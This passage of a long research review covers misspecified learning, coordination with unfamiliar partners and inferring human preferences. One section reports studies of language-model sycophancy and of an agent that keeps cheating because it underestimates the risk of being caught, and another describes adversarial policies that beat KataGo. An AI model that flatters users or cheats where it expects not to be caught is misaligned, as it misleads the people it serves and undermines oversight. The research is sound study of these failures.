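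Suppose the instructor starts by praising performances above 0 and criticising those below. Bad performances average −0.8 and the ones that follow them average 0, so criticism appears to raise performance by 0.8. Praise appears to lower it by the same amount. The instructor responds by criticising some good performances too. If a dishonest comment carries a penalty of twice the performance's distance from 0 (a factor chosen for illustration), the instructor ends up criticising everything below 0.88, or 81% of performances. The instructor then incurs an average penalty of about 0.26 per comment for no benefit.

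The instructor uses both praise and criticism all the time, so more experimentation wouldn't help. But an instructor whose model allowed for the possibility that exceptional performances tend to be followed by ordinary ones would learn that comments have no effect.

A misspecified model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who wrongly believes that the tax rate on extra income is constant, when it rises with income. Under their assumptions, the worker learns the correct average rate on extra income at the worker's own level of effort, and so works as much as someone who understands the tax. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate on all income for the rate on extra income works too much.

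When other players respond to an agent's behaviour, a wrong model may even benefit the agent. In the ultimatum game, a receiver who wrongly believed that every sender raises its offers after a refusal would keep refusing low offers, and a sender who knew this might offer more from the start. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) therefore examines which wrong models could survive in a population, and compares the actual payoffs of agents with different models once their play has settled.

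### Sycophancy and deception in language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to explain why training fails to remove some faults in language models, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like being agreed with. Xu and colleagues show that a learner with a particular wrong model of these ratings can become sycophantic even if people prefer honest answers.

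In their model, the learner either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the user. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The learner represents both with a single number, θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. If it agrees in a share s of its answers, the value of θ that minimises K is

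θ* = s · p_S + (1 − s) · (1 − p_H)

The learner assumes that the approval rates for agreeing with the user and for correcting the user add up to 100%. It agrees if θ*, its estimate of the approval rate for agreement, is above 0.5. Suppose the true rates are 70% for agreement and 90% for correction. If the learner always agrees, it observes 70% approval, infers that correction would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects the user, it infers that agreement would get only 10%, and keeps correcting. If it does some of each, it drifts towards agreement when it agrees in more than two thirds of its answers, and towards correction otherwise.

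If neither action wins approval half the time, the learner never settles. With rates of 20% for agreement and 40% for correction, agreeing makes correction look 80% successful, and correcting makes agreement look 60% successful. The four main cases are:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Learner with the one-number model | Learner with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
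| 30% | 70% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 70% | 90% | Continues what it mostly does already | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Corrects |

A learner with a correct model is honest whenever honesty wins more approval than agreement. The misspecified learner is reliably honest only if correction wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, the confident invention of facts, by replacing agreement with fluency.

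In one model of deception, an agent can act honestly for a sure reward of 10, or cheat and gain 100 if it succeeds but lose 100 if it is caught. Cheating is the better choice if the risk of being caught is below 45%. The agent learns this risk from experience, but its estimate can never leave a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 10% and the true risk is 90%, repeated cheating only raises the estimate to 10%, and further evidence cannot raise it any higher. The agent then expects to gain an average of 80 each time it cheats, but actually loses an average of 80.

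An agent whose range is 90% to 100% never cheats. Xu and colleagues recommend building such pessimism into AI systems instead of relying on rewards alone. But this agent would also refrain from cheating if the risk were zero, and would earn 10 instead of 100. That would be maladaptive by its own reward, although its owner might prefer that it not cheat.

The mathematical predictions assume that an agent has these beliefs. To find out whether language models behave as predicted, Xu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without retraining them. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with or correct the user. It then received a score of 1 or 0, with fixed probabilities for each action. The prompt included the last 10 rounds and an instruction to maximise user satisfaction.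 The researchers ran 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of probabilities, and repeated each run 10 times.

The models were most reliably honest where the theory predicts honesty. Their behaviour varied between runs when both actions usually won approval, and they switched most often when both usually failed. But a much simpler habit, repeating an action after a success and changing it after a failure, would produce a similar pattern, with few switches when both actions usually succeed and constant switching when both usually fail. Xu and colleagues assume that the models confuse satisfaction with agreement, but do not measure this belief. An experimenter could measure it by asking a model, after several failed corrections, how often agreement would succeed. If the one-number model is right, the estimate should rise with every failed correction, even if the tested model has never tried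 agreeing.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that its estimate of the risk was below 10% and that it rarely changed this belief, even after failures. It kept cheating nearly every time, even when it was always caught. They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90% and also that safety was its highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its belief. The results show that the models followed these instructions despite the evidence, but they don't show that training gives a model such beliefs.

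Xu and colleagues describe a single agent in a stationary environment, where the probability of each outcome after an action never changes. This is a reasonable approximation for a model that interacts once with each of many users. It fits a lasting relationship less well, because the user's responses can change in ways that either correct the learner's behaviour or entrench it. A user who notices the flattery may approve of it less often. If approval of agreement falls from 70% to 40% while approval of correction stays at 90%, the misspecified learner becomes honest. A user who gets used to flattery may start to resent corrections, and if approval of correction falls below half, only agreement is stable.

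Esponda and Pouzo's original framework has the same limit, because it leaves out players who try to influence one another's future moves. The version with a changing state can include a partner that follows a fixed rule, such as tit for tat. If the partner is also learning, its rule changes during the game, and these results no longer establish how the two players will end up behaving.

### A grain of truth

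Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved a more encouraging result for players who all learn about one another. Under certain conditions, Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The players must know the game, choose the best response to their beliefs, and give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this last condition a grain of truth.

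Even a very small grain is enough to make a learner's predictions accurate. If the learner gives the true strategy a starting probability of w, it gives any course of play at least w times its true probability. The total relative entropy of its predictions, added up over all rounds, is therefore at most ln(1/w), which is 6.9 when w is 1 in 1,000. Because this limit holds however many rounds are played, the errors must shrink towards zero.

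However, the predictions concern only what actually happens. The learner that assigns a 3% probability to its partner being a copier has a grain of truth, and it correctly predicts defection in every round. Two players in a Nash equilibrium might also both defect, so the outcome is consistent with the theorem, even though the learner could earn nearly three times as much with this partner.

A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. Leike and colleagues describe a case in the repeated prisoner's dilemma where two players do have one. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The set includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the other player does. The best response to any belief about such a partner is to cooperate until the partner seems likely to defect soon, and then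 defect for ever. This response is also in the set, so the two players have a grain of truth about each other.

If the players also consider tit for tat, the condition fails. A player that might be facing tit for tat may want to cooperate after a defection to restore mutual cooperation. The original strategies never do this, and tit for tat only copies the other player's last move, regardless of what the player believes. The best response may therefore fall outside the enlarged set. Adding that response changes which strategies the players think possible, which may change the best response again.

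Leike and colleagues cite several general impossibility results, including two by the economist John Nachbar. Nachbar argues, roughly, that if a set of strategies is varied enough to be a reasonable guess about an unknown opponent, the best response to beliefs about that set tends to lie outside it. Two players who reason in the same way would then each use a strategy that the other considers impossible. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found a similar difficulty with partners of equal depth.

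Leike and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a very large set that includes every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. To define it, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. The program may itself consult the oracle, which could create a paradox. For example, a program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle prevents this by naming each output with equal probability, so that neither is more likely.

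With this set, Bayesian players who know the game meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach, with separate results for known repeated games and for games the players have to learn. But no ordinary program can compute the oracle exactly. A program can approximate it with answers that are eventually right, but it has no way to detect when it has run long enough. Leike and colleagues call their results purely theoretical. A real agent has to use a much smaller set of strategies, which may well exclude its partner's.

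### When exploration helps and what it costs

Exploration means trying an action that doesn't currently look best in order to learn from it. It can help the learner that assigns a 3% probability to its partner being a copier, because cooperating once would reveal what kind of partner it has. It doesn't help the learner that assumes a fixed probability of cooperation, or the instructor who ignores chance, because they already see the relevant evidence and misread it. They need more hypotheses.

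A Bayesian agent that plans ahead explores when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. At a discount factor of 0.99, testing for a copier is worthwhile if the agent thinks the probability of facing one is above about 0.5%, so the learner that puts it at 3% would run the test. But however patient an agent is, it will not run the test if it considers a disastrous result too likely.

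Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose a side of a coin. The first player wins if they choose the same side, and the second wins otherwise. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of this obvious pattern. It never tries this because it began almost certain that any departure from its routine would reduce its reward to zero for ever. The first player has the same belief about its own routine. Both have a grain of truth, meaning that each gives the truth some probability from the start, but neither knows what game it is playing, and their play never approaches a Nash equilibrium.

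One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. A learner that assigns a 3% probability to its partner being a copier would act on that hypothesis about once in 33 draws. It would then cooperate, and the partner's reply would show that the partner is a copier. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over their large set of possibilities, the players approach a Nash equilibrium even in a game they don't know at first. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that they may still end up defecting, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

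A learner can lose a lot by testing a partner that retaliates. Suppose a learner and its partner have always cooperated. The partner might cooperate whatever the learner does, in which case the learner could earn 5 per round by defecting. Or the partner might copy the learner's last move, or cooperate until the learner first defects and then always defect. As long as the learner cooperates, it can't tell these partners apart.

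The learner could test its partner by defecting once, cooperating in the next round while it watches the reply, and then doing whatever is best. At a discount factor of 0.9, uninterrupted cooperation is worth 30. The test raises this total to 48.2 if the partner always cooperates. The total falls slightly to 29.3 with the copier, because the pair soon returns to cooperation, and to 13.1 with the unforgiving partner, because the learner can then do no better than defect from then on. The test is sensible only if the learner considers an unconditional cooperator almost as likely as an unforgiving one.

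Many learning programs don't make this calculation and explore at a fixed rate. A program that defects at random in 1% of rounds has a 63% chance of provoking an unforgiving partner within 100 rounds. Thompson sampling has a similar problem. If the agent assigns a non-negligible probability to its partner being an unconditional cooperator, it will sooner or later act on that hypothesis and defect. Leike and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares what the agent earns from the present moment on with the most it could still earn. Once the agent has provoked an unforgiving partner, its best remaining option is to defect, so its later play counts as optimal.

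Retaliation can also keep a learner from discovering that its model is wrong. If a learner opens with defection against an unforgiving partner, it gains nothing by cooperating later, because the partner keeps defecting. It would get the same replies from a partner that always defects, so it can't discover in that relationship that cooperating from the start would have earned it 3 per round. It might learn this from other partners of the same kind, if it opens with cooperation often enough and recognises that they are alike.

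## Policies trained with the wrong partners

An implicit agent model is tuned to the partners an agent trained with, and it can fail with others. A driver who has only driven in Britain keeps left out of habit, without thinking about what other drivers will do, and this is safe only where they keep left too.

Many researchers train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, self-play searches for the pair of policies that earns the highest average reward together. Each policy becomes a good response to its partner, but not necessarily to other policies. Researchers can test this in cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners from separate training runs.

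### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

Self-play trains the agent to pull one of the nine levers worth 1, and chance determines which one. The agent scores 1 with its own partner. With a stranger trained in the same way, it scores only if both learned to pull the same lever, so it averages 1/9, or about 0.11. If both had learned to pull the one lever worth 0.9, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

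The agent's implicit model is that its partner will pull, say, lever 3. If the partner pulls lever 7, the agent scores 0, when it could have scored 1 with a correct model of this partner. If only this agent switched to the odd lever, it would score 0 with every self-play agent, because they never pull that lever. If a stranger pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, the odd lever is the better choice when 0.9q > (1 − q)/9, which means q is above about 11%. Two agents can score 0.9 only if their designers chose a training method that leads both of them to the odd lever.

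### Losses with separately trained partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how far agents overfit to their partners in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired every first player with every second player. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average reward of the other pairs.

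In laser tag, two players move through a small maze and score by hitting each other with a beam. On one map, pairs that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points, while pairs that had not trained together earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where players saw less of their surroundings, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. The loss was only 0.3% in a game of gathering apples and 2.2% in a game where both players had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these two games need no coordination, so a policy can fit a single partner without losing much with others.

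The loss was far greater in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by stacking the cards of each colour in order. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Partners can also agree that a hint means something else. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. These agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a certain colour to announce that it would discard its first card, but its partner took the same hint as a sign that the second card would be played.

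### People as partners in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked, with five kitchens, to test agents with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). They recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner.

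Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than with a simulated person.

Some failures show what the self-play agents had come to rely on. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person began filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues also tested the implicit model directly by using each policy to predict what the human players did. The imitation policy predicted this much better than the self-play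 policies, which did badly.

People adapted to the agents during a game, which probably reduced the measured loss. In a cramped kitchen, for example, they could learn which route the agent kept taking and stay out of its way. A simulated partner that never adapts is a harsher test than a person.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

These failures may instead be ordinary failures to generalise. A person who leaves plates on several counters puts the agent in situations it never met in training, and it may perform badly there with any partner. A better model of the partner would not fix that. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, because their imitation of people behaved more erratically than a self-play agent and so gave its partner practice in more situations.

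The researchers thought unfamiliar situations were unlikely to explain the loss, partly because of tests with a planning program. A planner works out its next move afresh from any situation, so it can handle unfamiliar ones. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner that assumed an optimal partner did well with a copy of itself but badly with a simulated person. It did better when the researchers gave it the exact model of that person, so the wrong agent model caused the loss, at least for the planner. When they gave it a model trained on other people's games instead, it got stuck in loops.

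*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Button Game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. An odd number always means one animal and an even number the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without knowing Alice's habits. But Bobs trained in self-play failed with new Alices because they had learned what only a few of the bulbs meant. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice scored perfectly with every Alice.

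In the Button Game, Bob only has to learn what all the bulbs mean. The lever game has just one situation and both players know it completely, so only a wrong expectation about the partner can explain the failure.

Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the loss in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. They let ten agents play with one another, saved every tenth position, and started later training games from these positions. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it practised in more situations but gained no experience of how others behave. The gaps between self-play and cross-play scores were:

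| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

In Forced Coordination, unfamiliar situations therefore account for most of the gap. Gessler and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Overcooked in general, but a large gap remains in Coordination Ring, where agents can circulate in either direction. The saved positions also came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so they were better prepared for each other than they could be for new partners.

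Gessler and colleagues then designed six kitchens in which one cook sees the recipe and the other doesn't. In some, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe for a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, which a new partner can't read. Starting from saved positions left a gap of more than 130 points in five of these kitchens, because practice in more situations doesn't teach an agent another pair's code.

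An experimenter could separate the two explanations for a particular failure by changing partners in the middle of a game. The agent would play with a stranger until they stopped making progress. The experimenter would then replace the stranger with a partner that follows the conventions the agent learned in training, leaving every onion and plate where it was. If the pair started delivering soup again, the agent could handle the situation, and the stranger's behaviour was the problem. If they stayed stuck, the situation was probably too unfamiliar. A planner that follows the same conventions would be a better replacement than a copy of the agent, because the situation might be just as unfamiliar to the copy.

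### Training without arbitrary conventions

One remedy is to prevent agents from settling on conventions that a stranger could not guess. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In the lever game, one can swap any of the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, one can swap the colours. Other-play maximises

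E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random and E is the average over these draws. In practice, each agent sees its own relabelled version of the game during training.

If both players pull the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine ordinary levers, their average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, because random relabelling spreads the partner's ordinary choices evenly. The score is 0.11 when p is 0 and reaches a maximum of 0.9 when p is 1. In the simulations, other-play agents learned to pull the odd lever and scored 0.9 when paired with agents trained separately by the same method.

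Deeper reasoning about the partner does not lead to the odd lever. A player that expects a random partner earns 0.1 on average from an ordinary lever and 0.09 from the odd one, so it pulls an ordinary lever. A player that reasons one level deeper expects this and pulls the same lever, and so on at every level. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents in levels like these and also trained a population of agents together, but neither method produced good cross-play.

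Adding other-play to the self-play method raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. Other-play combined with an extra task, in which the agent predicted whether each of its cards was playable, raised it to 22.07. The extra task alone raised the score to 17.65, so other-play accounts for only part of the combined gain. Other-play also doesn't remove some secret codes. For example, an agent can use a hint of any colour to announce that it will play its fifth card, and swapping the colours does not change that code.

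Twenty members of a board game club each played Hanabi once with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and once with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so an agent that does well with similarly trained partners can still play poorly with people.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) aims to keep agents from forming such codes in the first place. At the first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint about red cards then conveys only which cards are red, so the agent can't learn to rely on a code. At each further level, the agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from the policy one level below, which lets some conventions develop in a predictable order. The paper reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play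 agents scored 23.98 points in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program trained to imitate people. Off-belief agents lost much less in cross-play, and at every level they scored higher than other-play agents when paired with the imitation program.

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries in advance, and off-belief learning works best where players can pass on information whose meaning doesn't depend on a convention. Other-play raised the average cross-play score in all six new Overcooked kitchens, but in the simpler kitchen with a recipe button it still reached only 4 points, compared with 122 in self-play. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief agents to do well in the kitchens with a button and badly in those where partners must work out a code during the game, but they did not test them.

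### Training with varied partners

The other main remedy is to train an agent with many partners, which is most useful when the agent has time to learn how its current partner behaves. It helps little in the one-move lever game, where an agent trained with self-play partners spread evenly over the nine ordinary levers still does best with an ordinary lever and still averages 0.11. If the game lasts 12 rounds and each player sees the other's choice, the agent learns from the same training to copy its partner. With a partner that always pulls the same ordinary lever, it would average 0.11 in the first round and score 1 in each of the other 11. An agent that always pulled the odd lever would score nothing with this partner.

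Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in levels, pairing each agent with a mixture of policies from the levels below. In laser tag, this reduced the largest loss with separately trained partners from 71.7% to 15.0%. In the game of reaching destinations, where agents had not overfitted, it lowered the average score of separately trained partners from 106.32 points to 91.49.

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. Such a pool can still leave out important kinds of human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Every agent in the pool learns to make onion soup because it earns more reward. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent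 trained with this pool spoils it. Adding more self-play agents to the pool would not help, because they would learn to make onion soup too.

A designer can also make the pool more varied by training new partners to play badly with those already in it, which forces the new partners to find different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) adds a safeguard to this idea in a method called CoMeDi. In a study with people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the CoMeDi agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

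In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent with a pool of these agents as partners, also across many kitchens, and had it predict what the next moment of the game would look like. Predicting this accurately requires some idea of what the partner will do.

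A simple foraging game shows why it helps to vary both the environment and the partners in training. Two agents score only if they go to the same one of two goals, as in a lever game with two levers, but played on a map. Agents trained in self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners. The self-play agents had practised in many situations, so their poor scores came from lacking an adequate model of partners with other conventions.

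In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The agent trained in varied kitchens with varied partners scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the agent acted on this information in at least one recurring position. It put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with an unskilled partner it tended to finish filling another pot so that at least one soup would get made.

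More variety in a pool doesn't guarantee a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each of four pools differed in their choices of action. On average, their own pool varied least and the CoMeDi pool varied most. Their agent's advantage may come from the varied kitchens, the prediction task or the particular differences among its partners. When they removed the prediction task, cross-play scores fell clearly. They say the agent recognises a partner's general skill rather than what that partner intends to do next.

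Tests with people also cover few situations. Zhang and colleagues used two kitchens, as did *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), which had 40 participants. Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play score in four of the six new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, but it never averaged more than 46 points in any of the six. Self-play agents, by comparison, scored at least 145 with their own partners in every kitchen with a reported score. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of training partners might do better.

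### Opponents unlike any in training

Self-play has worked much better in competitive games than in cooperative ones, and Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small examples. In the first, a program competes against a person and picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In any two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays perfectly will do at least as well as its guaranteed score, whatever its opponent does. In the second example, the program and the person share their reward. The program picks a move that leads to 8 points if the person does their part, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1.

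Programs trained by self-play still fail in some positions, and an opponent can search for those positions. Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. They kept a trained runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker learned to collapse on the ground in odd postures rather than block, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner's learned response to its opponent made it vulnerable. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, this tactic largely stopped working, although the runner then did worse against normal blockers.

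In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a similar attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The attacking program doesn't play Go well by normal standards. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and expert human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

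A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences in 2024: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variants of the same ring trick. Adding one more opponent to training did less to fix the general weakness than the researchers had hoped.

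KataGo's defeat is better described as an ordinary failure to generalise than as the result of a wrong agent model. Both players see the whole board, and whether a ring of stones can survive against best play doesn't depend on who the opponent is. If KataGo evaluated these rings correctly, it could defend itself without a model of the attacker. A wrong agent model still contributed indirectly, because in self-play KataGo faced only opponents that played like itself, and they rarely created such positions.

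### When predicting the opponent pays off

An agent can combine a learned policy with an explicit prediction of its opponent. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), a conference paper available by October 2026, examines when this helps. A learner and an opponent compete for food on a small grid with walls, and each sees only the cells within a certain distance. One learner received a map of where its opponent was probably heading, which a separate network estimated from past observations. A second learner had the same design but no map. Both trained against a greedy opponent that goes for the nearest food but changes course if it predicts that the learner will get there first.

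The map helped most clearly during training. With a learning rule that looks only one step ahead, the ordinary learner often ended up with a poor policy, and one training run failed completely. The learner with the map never failed in this way. Some of this benefit remained when the researchers blanked out the map after training, so the learner did not always need the predictions during play.

With a rule that looks three steps ahead, both learners trained successfully, and the predictions themselves mattered more. On a grid with seven widely spread pieces of food, the learner with the map had the following average advantage over the ordinary learner, in pieces of food per game:

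| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, map blanked out | Thin fog | Thin fog, map blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, met in training | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple, new to the learner | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker, new to the learner | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The simple opponent picks a piece of food at random and walks to it. The tracker sees everything and tries to take the food nearest to the learner. Predicting the tracker's target helps the learner little, because the target depends on the learner's own position, which it already knows. On another grid, where food was packed closely together, the map also gave little advantage once training had succeeded, because losing one piece of food mattered little when another was nearby.

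Petran and Edelkamp ran only three training runs per condition, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For example, the advantage of 0.31 against the simple opponent in thick fog has a standard deviation of 0.31. All the opponents follow fixed rules. The network that draws the map had also encountered the simple opponent in its earlier training, so only the learner's policy was new to it.

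In five of the six cases, the learner did worse with the map blanked out than a learner that had never had the map. Some of this loss may have occurred because the learner never saw a blank map in training. The test also shows only what happens when a prediction is missing. To measure the harm from a wrong agent model, one could give the learner a map that assigns high probability to the wrong food and see how much it loses before it stops relying on the map.

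## Misjudging how rational people and language models are

A program that assists people often has to infer what they want from what they do. A music service, for example, infers your tastes from the songs you skip. To do this, it needs an agent model that connects wants with actions, and the usual model treats people as sensible but somewhat erratic. If the program misjudges how erratic people are, it can also misjudge how much they want something, however long it watches them.

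### Inferring wants from choices

The noisy-rational model assumes that a person chooses better options more often, with random errors of a fixed size. For two options, A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(–βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more the person values A than B, and β is the assumed reliability of the person's choices. This is the softmax rule for two actions, where β is 1 divided by the temperature, so a higher β means more consistent choices.

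A machine that knows how often the person picks A can solve the formula for Δ:

Δ = ln[P / (1 – P)] / β

Suppose a person picks A 70% of the time, which makes the logarithm about 0.85. A machine that assumes β = 1 infers that Δ is 0.85, but if β is really 0.2, Δ is about 4.2. Suppose also that the machine can swap a B for an A, and that its reward for each swap is the person's benefit, Δ, minus 1. It should swap whenever Δ exceeds 1. Because it infers a Δ below 1, it does nothing, and misses a reward of about 3.2 each time the person ends up with B.

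Observing 10,000 more choices would not help. The machine would estimate the 70% more precisely, but its model would still fit perfectly, because the choices depend only on β multiplied by Δ. To find β, the machine needs choices between options whose difference in value is already known. If two options differ in value by 1 and the person picks the better one 55% of the time, β is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

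A wrong β does no harm if the machine only has to choose between A and B for the person, because it picks A either way. The error matters when the machine weighs Δ against something it has measured separately, such as the cost of a swap. It also matters if people are more reliable in some kinds of choice than in others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model to people's choices between gambles, with separate values of β for gains and losses, and found that β was moderate for gains and close to zero for losses.

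A machine that uses a single β could then get a person's priorities the wrong way round. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's β is 0.5 for gains and 0.05 for losses, and that they pick the larger of two gains 70% of the time and avoid the larger of two losses 60% of the time. A machine that assumes β is 0.5 for both infers a difference of 1.7 between the gains and 0.8 between the losses. It concludes that the gains matter more, although the true difference between the losses is 8.1.

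### How a wrong model of the person distorts the inference

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole sequences of actions. A machine watches someone perform a task and looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various flaws in their decision-making. They compared a machine that had the correct model of the flaw with one that always assumed the person was noisily rational, with a β of 10. The wrong model impaired the inference far more than the flaws themselves did.

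In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is too far away for them to consider. A machine that assumes the person is far-sighted concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

A machine can sometimes learn more about preferences from a person who makes mistakes than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows how the person errs. A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B picks A every time, whether A is better by 1 or by 100. An erratic person picks A more often when the difference is larger, so the machine can estimate the difference from how often they pick A.

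No machine will have a perfect model of people, so theorists have asked how much a small error matters. Two papers on this question are *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

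A tiny error in the machine's model of a person can lead to a huge error in the reward it infers. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a very narrow strip of numbers next to 1. If the machine sees a single choice from that strip, it concludes that the person wants high numbers, even though its model is wrong only about the strip.

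Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because they had to place the quirk exactly where the observed action was. The strip must also be so narrow that the person rarely picks a number in it, or the model would no longer be nearly correct.

The encouraging result requires that an action which becomes less attractive as the reward parameter rises never becomes more attractive again. (The technical condition is strong log-concavity.) The average squared error in the inferred parameter then has an upper limit:

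E[(θ̂ – θ)²] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ is the true parameter and θ̂ is the machine's estimate. D is the relative entropy between the person's actual choices and the choices the machine's model predicts for someone with the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes one reward from another. If c stays the same, halving D halves the limit.

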